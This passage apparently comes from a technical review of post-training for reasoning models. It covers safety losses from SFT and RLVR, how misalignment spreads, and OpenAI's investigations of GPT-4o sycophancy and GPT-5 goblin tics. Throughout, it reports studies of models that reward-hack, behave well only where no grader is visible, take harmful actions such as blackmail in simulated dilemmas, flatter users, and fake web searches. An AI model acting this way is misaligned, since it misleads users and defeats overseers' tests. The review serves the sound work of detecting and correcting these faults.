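| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average fall in harmful replies after RLVR comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful replies to 60% of the prompts before training and so had relatively few refusals to lose. Harmful replies increased in the other four runs. Three of these started from instruction-tuned models, as a real pipeline usually would, and their increases were about 1 to 4 points. The changes in the 7-billion-parameter models are small enough to be chance. The 32-billion-parameter model's change probably isn't, because its rate of harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest dataset, which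 has 1,000 prompts, although it barely changed on the other four.

RLVR still did much less damage than SFT, but it also taught the larger model much less. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 13.3% to 16.7%, the equivalent of one more problem out of 30, while the two SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A run that hardly changes what a model can do may well leave its refusals unchanged too. Qwen2.5-7B counts against this explanation, because its AIME accuracy rose from 0.3% to 15.6% while its harmful replies increased by less than three points. However, that model had only been through pretraining, so it had no safety training to lose. None of the runs tested a safety-trained model whose reasoning improved as much with RLVR as it did with SFT here.

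Cho and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every harmful request and found that a different prompt template changed the harm scores. A designer who compares refusals before and after a stage therefore needs to use the same template both times, preferably the one users will encounter.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a large safety gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. A reward model scored the safety of the replies from 0 to 1. On questions about deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.91. Because the two models were trained separately, part of the gap may come from safety training that the reasoning model never had. Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison, because the same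 parameters can answer with or without written reasoning. It scored 0.90 on the deception questions without reasoning and 0.71 with it.

For the distilled model, Jia and colleagues also scored the final answer separately from the whole response. The whole response was markedly less safe, so a test of final answers alone will miss some of the unsafe content.

SFT on reasoning traces seems to explain more of the losses than training on mathematics does. Three runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and were meant to improve mathematical reasoning, but both SFT runs did more damage than the RLVR run. The choice of traces also matters, since the s1.1 model gave harmful replies far more often than OpenThinker. It also scored lower on AIME, so better reasoning doesn't explain the extra harm. None of these studies compared SFT with RLVR while holding the prompts and the improvement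 in reasoning constant, which would settle the matter.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a reasoning model worse at mathematics and coding. Huang and colleagues called this loss the safety tax in a 2025 paper. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that safety tuning can cause this loss unless developers stage and balance the training carefully.

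Jia and colleagues measured the tax on two reasoning models. They tried SFT on three datasets of safety-oriented reasoning (R2D-R1, SafeChain and STAR-1). They also tried contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), a preference method that contrasts safe and unsafe reasoning, and reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts. For reinforcement learning, a general-purpose reward model scored the policy's own responses, and a KL penalty limited how much the policy changed. In the table, "refuses" is the refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests based on regulations and company policies. "Reasoning" is the average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

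| Safety training | R1-Distill-7B: refuses | R1-Distill-7B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: refuses | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5% | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 50.6% | 43% | 59.9% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 52.7% | 29% | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5% | 51% | 68.1% |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 41% | 52.0% | 55% | 64.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 55.9% | 58% | 68.5% |

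The loss of reasoning accuracy varies a great deal between datasets. SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's reasoning accuracy by nearly eight points and raised its refusals by three points. SFT on SafeChain lowered both. STAR-1 raised refusals substantially in both Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill without lowering average reasoning accuracy, although R1-Distill lost 1.7 points on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT often weakens reasoning when it improves safety, which is accurate for two of their three datasets.

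The training method also matters. On the R2D-R1 data, CPO damaged reasoning less than SFT in both models and produced at least as many refusals. On the STAR-1 prompts, reinforcement learning beat SFT on refusals by seven points in both models and was slightly ahead on average reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, however, Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points after reinforcement learning and gained 0.3 after SFT.

One likely reason is that SFT trains the policy to imitate responses from another source. The STAR-1 responses came from DeepSeek-R1, and SFT on them raised the AttaQ safety score of the DeepSeek-distilled model by 0.39. IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, which has a different architecture and training history, gained only 0.02, though it started from a higher score. The researchers found that the distilled model assigned higher probability to the STAR-1 text than Granite did, so the data fitted the distilled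 model better. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on responses it already produces, and the update can make safe ones more likely without forcing the policy to copy an unfamiliar style. Jia and colleagues cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models forget less with online reinforcement learning than with SFT.

RLVR mostly preserved refusals, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the verifiable reward. But Jia and colleagues preserved reasoning with a learned reward model. Both groups trained on the policy's own responses, which may be the more important factor.

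*Beyond SFT* also offers a less convincing explanation, that SFT harms reasoning by restricting exploration. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it often changes direction. On AIME 2024 mathematics problems, SFT lowered the average from 3.12 to 2.73, while reinforcement learning left it at 3.00. But the evidence that SFT restricts exploration comes from the STAR-1 model, whose accuracy on the same problems rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%.

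Neither AttaQ nor AIR-Bench penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, so some of the improvement could be overcaution. *AlphaAlign* (2025) addresses overcaution in the reward. A program checks whether the final answer is a refusal and compares the result with the prompt's label, harmful or harmless. A second check requires the model to write some safety reasoning before it answers. The method needs no example reasoning for the model to imitate, so it avoids the mismatch that limited SFT on Granite. However, it depends on correct labels. If harmless questions about medicines or security are labelled harmful, training will teach the model to refuse them. A binary refusal check also can't distinguish a curt refusal from one that directs the user to help.

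A reward on the model's written reasoning can also conflict with the reward on its answer and make the reasoning less informative.

### Repairing a fault with later preference training

Reinforcement learning can also teach a fault that developers later want to remove. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments where they knew it could get reward by cheating. The model learned to cheat, then took actions much more harmful than cheating in simulated tests. Its starting checkpoint had not taken such actions. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or no reward to gain from misbehaving.

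If a model behaves well in ordinary conversation but harmfully in tasks with a visible grader, a corrective stage made of ordinary conversations contains almost no examples of the fault to penalise, however many prompts it has. The harmful behaviour then changes only if what the model learns in conversation generalises to those tasks. This is a prediction based on where the fault appeared, not a measured result.

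MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. After a later stage of RLHF, their model still misbehaved in some contexts but not others, a pattern they called context-dependent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) follows up on that finding and tests several repairs in a simpler setting, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning.

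Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful or dishonest answers to questions unrelated to programming. They call this spread from a narrow fault to broader ones emergent misalignment. They then trained the model on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. With the full 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

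The remaining fault is small. The 0.41% rate amounts to about ten of 2,400 answers (three training runs, eight questions, 100 answers to each), mainly from two of the questions. When the researchers instead trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% chat, the same cue produced misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. The later chat stage seems to have repaired most of the damage, even in the coding format, which it never used. But a developer who checked only the standard questions would have concluded that no damage remained.

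Adding chat data to the same stage as the insecure code worked much less well than using a later stage. With 20% insecure code and 80% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding cue. The code examples keep teaching the fault throughout training, and the chat examples never show the model how to behave in a coding task. The model can fit both by learning to behave differently in each setting. A later stage has no insecure code to maintain this difference in behavior, which may be why it did better.

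### Changing the training instructions

Developers can also try to limit the spread while the model is learning the fault. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that permits the unwanted behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on a coding task. The model can then earn the reward without learning to act against the user's wishes. Developers leave the instruction out when they release the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning.

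Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can leave a model misaligned when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

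Another experiment tested whether it helps to train on the model's own responses, as reinforcement learning does. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to behave well otherwise, then trained it on its responses with the same instruction. When they repeated the instruction at test time, 11.6% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after the same training on answers written by Qwen3-32B. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment that similar or opposite instructions would otherwise have triggered. The benefit was substantial for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

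An instruction can strengthen the association it was meant to prevent. In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that induced an unwanted persona whenever a prompt used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be that character in 31% of tests. With inoculation, most models almost never did, but repeating the training instruction brought the rate close to 100%. Sometimes an instruction with the opposite meaning was enough to bring the persona back. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only very similar wording had this effect.

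Production reinforcement learning resembles the more favourable of these conditions, because the model trains on its own responses and usually reasons before answering. Inoculation may therefore work better there than in most of these experiments. Tests after this training still need to include the training instruction and close variations of it, because users and developers may write similar prompts for innocent reasons.

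### Matching the corrective prompts to the fault

The prompts in a corrective stage should probably match the settings where the model learned the fault. For example, a fault learned in coding tasks with tools and visible tests calls for corrective examples that also include them. Anthropic's work on its Claude 4 models supports this advice but also shows its limits.

Those models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional ethical dilemmas where they could use tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training had encouraged this, whether other training had, or whether the safety training had failed to cover such situations. They settled mainly on the last explanation. Nearly all the safety data consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining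 in situations that looked unlike those conversations. The fault therefore came from a gap in coverage, not from reinforcement learning, but it is similarly hard to correct through chat data.

To widen the coverage of their existing reinforcement-learning prompts about harmful requests, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The user requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Mixing these versions into the training made the model improve faster on the held-out dilemmas, by a small but significant amount. So even superficial features of the setting can affect whether safety training carries over.

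In their SFT experiments, the researchers generated about 10,000 examples very similar to the test dilemmas, in all of which the assistant declined to do harm. Training on them lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then wrote new responses to the same kind of prompts, this time with the assistant explaining its ethical reasoning, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, with 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

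Close matching was also unnecessary, since a chat-only dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the 85-million-token set. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma gets careful advice from the assistant, which neither uses tools nor faces the dilemma itself. Most of the effect came from the quality of the responses. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

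The chat-only data also improved behaviour in a broader assessment. Training directly on scenarios like the test had lowered the measured rate of harmful actions without improving behaviour on separate audits. A corrective stage that matches a known failure too closely can therefore make the test that revealed it unreliable. It's safer to vary the features of the original setting and keep some combinations for testing only. The table of goals after each stage should then show separate results for ordinary chat and for tasks with tools, code or a visible grader.

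Other evidence favours broader safety data. Anthropic reported in 2026 that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The improvement appeared on a held-out test, even though the company hadn't found a definite cause. A designer can therefore make some progress before knowing which training stage is responsible.

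It is less clear how well such corrections survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues gave three of four versions of a small Claude model additional training on Anthropic's principles, then put all four through reinforcement learning. The advantage of the additional training persisted, but the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so the later reward supported what the models had already learned. The researchers say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. If developers return to those environments after a corrective stage, the model will start learning the same fault again.

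## Tracing a fault in a released model to the reward behind it

To stop a model from relearning a fault, developers need to find the reward that caused it. They often start looking only after users notice the fault in a released model. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, one into a GPT-4o update that was too eager to please and the other into a habit of mentioning goblins that persisted across several GPT-5 models.

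### Too much agreement in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please users at the expense of candour. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Developers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. After SFT, they use reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response.

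OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

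Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing rewards give a candid reply 0.10 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes takes 0.04 off that lead. The candid reply still leads by 0.06 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.02 after all three. If β is 0.02, the formula for a stage's optimum multiplies the odds of the candid reply by about 148 with no changes, by 20 with one change, and by 0.37 with all three. Each change on its own could pass a test that records only which reply the model usually gives. Measuring the size of the lead would show that each change removes a large part of it. The real case was messier, because changes to memory or data don't simply subtract from a reward.

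The problem was the relative strength of rewards that acted together within one update, so it wasn't strictly a case of a later stage undoing an earlier one. Moving user ratings to a separate, later stage wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the rewards of successive stages can add up too.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. None of the tests it required before release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intent.

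The company also ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. It compared their ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and usage. But the new reward also came from user ratings, so the test partly measured whether training had increased the approval it was meant to increase. If users like flattery when they rate it, both the reward and the test will overrate it, however many users take part. An independent check needs judges with different information, such as experts who know when the user is wrong, or the same users some weeks later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

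Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The New York Times later reported a sharper disagreement. According to The Decoder's summary of that investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic, and management chose it because users returned more often. In both accounts, people noticed a problem that did not show up in the measurements, and OpenAI went with the measurements. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the A/B results look good.

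OpenAI hasn't published results for the same update without the user-rating reward, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed. Sycophancy can also increase without any reward for approval. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) reports this in a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters trained on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing. For a model that can't reliably do the arithmetic, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a random guess. A reward for correctness can therefore teach agreement, and a developer who looked only at rewards for user approval would miss the cause.

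### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI searched its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

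Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were most common in responses from the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, and its system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The finding narrowed the search but did not establish the cause, because a prompt asking for playful language might produce goblins on its own.

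OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the percentage implies at least 21. If the reward were equally likely to score either kind of output higher, the outputs with creature words would score higher in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't report that difference.

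The company applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. When it tracked the habit during training, it found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rate doubled from 10% to 20% with the prompt, it might double from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The second increase is much smaller, but it applies to the 97.5% of responses produced without the prompt.

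Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as SFT examples. If a reward favours mentions of goblins, more rollouts contain them, and SFT on those rollouts makes the model mention goblins more often in later ones. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

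OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The change removed the prompt that most often triggered the habit, but a model that had already learned the habit still had it, and examples of it remained in the data. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

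This explanation fits the observations well, and the comparison of rollouts makes it better supported than the explanation for GPT-4o. But OpenAI hasn't published an ablation, a training run that leaves out one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. Without one, it is unclear how many of GPT-5.5's goblins came from SFT examples and how many from reinforcement learning.

### How a habit grows and spreads

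Soubki and colleagues derive a general form of the covariance formula that Cho and colleagues applied to safe responses, and it explains why comparing rollouts with and without a habit is useful. Let s be 1 for a response that contains the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. The habit's rate then changes by

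Cov(ω, s)

Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes from one generation to the next. If a share p of responses contains the habit, the covariance equals

p(1 − p)(average ω with the habit − average ω without it)

A habit becomes more common whenever updates favour the responses that contain it, even if the reward was meant for something else in those responses. A rare habit is easy to overlook because its growth is at first roughly proportional to how common it already is. If a habit appears in 0.1% of responses and each update raises its odds by 5%, its rate is only 0.16% after ten updates, but about 12% after a hundred.

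Dividing the change by p gives the relative growth. For a rare habit, this is close to the difference between the two averages of ω, whatever the starting rate. OpenAI saw similar relative growth with and without the Nerdy prompt, which therefore suggests that training changed the probability of goblin responses by similar factors in both settings. The formula can't explain why the factors were similar, because it describes changes in probability and not how learning generalises between prompts. It also doesn't identify the reward responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

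OpenAI's report prompted an independent experiment on how the habit of mentioning goblins spreads from one system prompt to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They repeated this with 15 training prompts. When Qwen learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. The habit spread much less when the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In that case, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with the training prompt than with the others.

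The researchers propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context. Across four behaviours, a habit tended to spread more widely when the model's activations under the training prompt were closer to those under its default prompt. For Qwen, the correlation between the distance separating these activations and the gap in behaviour averaged 0.72. The result for the playful prompt is consistent with OpenAI's figures, in which goblins were far more common in Nerdy responses than elsewhere. It also makes it plausible that reusing rollouts in SFT caused much of the later spread.

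Earlier training can make a habit spread further. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then taught the same habit under a specific prompt, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. When the second stage taught sycophancy instead, the earlier goblin training still reduced the gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. SFT examples that contain goblins in ordinary conversations could therefore teach the habit directly and also make habits from later persona training harder to contain. Nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models.

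### A procedure for finding the reward

The goblin investigation provides most of a procedure for tracing other faults. The designer first defines the behaviour so that a program or a grading model can count it, then measures its rate in separate groups of production responses. Responses can usefully be grouped by system prompt, product, language, memory use and tool access. For a fault such as cheating, they should also be grouped by whether the task has a visible grader, because the Claude model that Anthropic trained to cheat behaved well in many tests that had no visible grader. Rates per response matter more than totals, since a popular product can produce most of the examples without having the highest rate.

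The designer next takes tasks from the group with the highest rate, samples many rollouts for each, and separates those with the behaviour from those without. The comparison has to be between rollouts from the same task because tasks themselves differ. For example, responses to requests for fantasy stories naturally mention goblins more often, and they may also earn higher rewards for unrelated reasons. If the behaviour is very rare, the designer may have to ask the model for examples.

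The designer then scores both groups with every reward in the pipeline. The same scores can be used in agreement tables compiled before training, but here the designer sorts the responses by the suspect behaviour. The following figures are invented.

| Reward | Average with the behaviour | Average without it | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.0 | −0.01 |
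| User approval | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.02 |
| Persona | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.2 | +0.05 |

The persona reward has the smallest weight but contributes most to the problem. Removing it reduces the total advantage of the behaviour from 0.06 to 0.01, so the behaviour could still become more common, though more slowly. The designer would also have to deal with the user-approval reward, which a search for only the largest difference would miss.

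A reward can favour the behaviour itself or something that tends to accompany it. To find out which, the designer can edit the response and score it again, for example by replacing "a little goblin" with "a small bug". If the persona score falls, the reward favours the word. If it stays the same, the reward probably favours a playful tone that often comes with the word. Training spreads the habit in both cases, but in the second, removing the reward would also lose the tone the designer wanted, so it may be better to keep the reward and penalise the word. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the reward for correctness was sound, and the obvious change would be to how often the suggestions were right.

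The designer also needs to track the behaviour across training checkpoints, both where the reward applies and where it doesn't. Retiring a prompt may be enough for the current model if the behaviour becomes more common only under that prompt, but if it also increases elsewhere, the model needs further training or replacement. Searching the SFT and preference data then shows whether the next model is likely to learn the habit from examples. The search should cover related forms, such as the raccoons and pigeons on OpenAI's list, and somebody needs to read a sample of the matches so that the filter doesn't remove ordinary mentions of frogs.

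Finally, the designer removes or corrects the reward, filters the data and trains again. OpenAI both changed the reward and filtered the data to address the goblins. If there is enough compute, the designer can also do separate short runs from the same checkpoint, one without the reward and one without the suspect examples, to estimate how much each contributed. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes this evidence.

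Filtering is less reliable for faults that don't depend on particular words. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had acquired through SFT. Two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts didn't. The fault can apparently pass through examples that a filter doesn't catch, so the designer has to test the retrained model even when the filtered data looks clean.

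A designer who wants to keep a persona reward can try to confine its effects. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty for changing its responses under its default prompt. With the penalty, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one applies outside the stage's training prompts, where the unwanted spread occurs. This result comes from SFT on small models, so it isn't certain that the penalty would have contained the effects of the Nerdy reward.

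### What an instruction in the prompt can fix

OpenAI responded to both faults with new instructions before it had a full solution. It changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added a developer instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes this instruction.

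Such an instruction takes effect quickly and is easy to withdraw, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The habit can return wherever the instruction is missing, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction. Rollouts sampled without it can also carry the habit into the next model's SFT data. Because the instruction reduces mentions in production, counts of production responses no longer measure how strong the habit is, so developers need to keep testing the model without the instruction.

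An instruction may also fail to suppress a strongly trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it still accepted 26.2% of them when the system prompt told it to refuse. In another experiment, they used GRPO to train the same model on coding problems with a faulty grader. The model cheated in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating.

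Adding the penalty on default-prompt responses during that training reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, although the researchers never told the model which cheat to avoid. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated cheating, but it seemed to lower accuracy more. Under the training prompt, the model solved 40.7% of problems with the KL penalty and 44.2% with the new one, though this difference is uncertain because results varied between runs.

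### Replaying real conversations before release

Some of this work can happen before users see the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method they developed at OpenAI. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each known kind will be.

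They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

The researchers found one significant new fault in these releases, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. According to an OpenAI passage reposted by Jayjader, a forum user, this came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Replaying conversations would have revealed the fault before release. OpenAI later added a test for calculator hacking, which appears in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

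Predicting the rate of a known fault was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

The same replays could help detect verbal tics. If the old and new models answer the same conversations, a program can list the words whose frequency has risen most, so nobody has to suspect a particular word, such as "goblin", in advance. Detecting sycophancy would still require a grader designed to recognise it. The method also generates only one new response per conversation, so it could miss a model that gradually reinforces a user's false beliefs over many turns.

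## Choosing the order of stages or training on all rewards at once

A designer can train a model on conflicting rewards in successive reinforcement-learning stages or on all of them in one stage. In theory, the order of stages makes no difference if each stage reaches its optimum and uses the model from the previous stage as its reference. In practice, stages stop before reaching that optimum and change parameters that all prompts share, so order can matter a great deal. NVIDIA has published a detailed case for training in sequence, and it changed the order of its own stages between two generations of models.

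### Why NVIDIA changed its order

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT they ran RLHF, then reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check, then on mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

Part of the case for separate stages is practical. A program checks a mathematical answer almost instantly, but running code against tests takes much longer, so a batch that mixes the two has to wait for its slowest check. Separate stages also let developers choose the response length and sampling settings that suit each domain.

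Wang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning limits forgetting between stages. The policy trains on its own responses, so it keeps producing old behaviours that still earn reward. They add that the rewards of different stages overlap, since less repetition and fewer invented facts improve an answer in any domain. They removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts to keep the domains apart, and they put general stages before specialised ones so that general training wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

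RLHF went first because it shortened rambling responses, which left the model more room to finish its reasoning. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores through the first stages. ArenaHard uses a language model to estimate how people would rate the model's answers against a baseline's. IFEval uses a program to check explicit constraints, such as a word limit. AIME tests competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming.

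| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Instruction-following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 |

RLHF raised the programming score by 10.6 points without using a single programming prompt, which supports the argument about overlapping rewards, but it also lowered IFEval by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to similar prompts in the two domains and to a reward model that favours qualities at odds with strict constraints. Rewarding only constraints can also conflict with writing quality, because a program that checks only the length of a summary gives full marks to a badly written one. ArenaHard fell by 5.9 points over the two stages after RLHF, about a third of what RLHF had added. The paper's claim that later stages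 rarely degrade earlier results holds better for mathematics and code than for human preferences.

The researchers limited the damage to preference scores by combining both evaluators within the instruction-following stage. A response that breaks a constraint earns 0. A response that meets them all earns

1 + σ(z)

where z is its preference score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average, and σ is the logistic function, as in DPO. A compliant response one standard deviation above average earns 1.73, and one that is equally far below average earns 1.27. Good writing can't compensate for a broken constraint, but it decides between responses that break none. Even this pipeline, built around the idea of separate stages, therefore needed two rewards in one stage where the goals conflicted most.

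Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the first two steps in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token. They started with instruction-following and moved RLHF to after joint training on science questions, tool use and structured output. They found that instruction-following training could harm human-preference scores, while later RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction-following. Training instruction-following early also produced a strong teacher for a distillation stage between instruction-following training and RLHF.

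The results fit this reasoning. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench, another test of checkable constraints, after the instruction-following stage, and 82.9% at the end of the pipeline. The distillation stage may have helped maintain the score, since it included instruction-following prompts.

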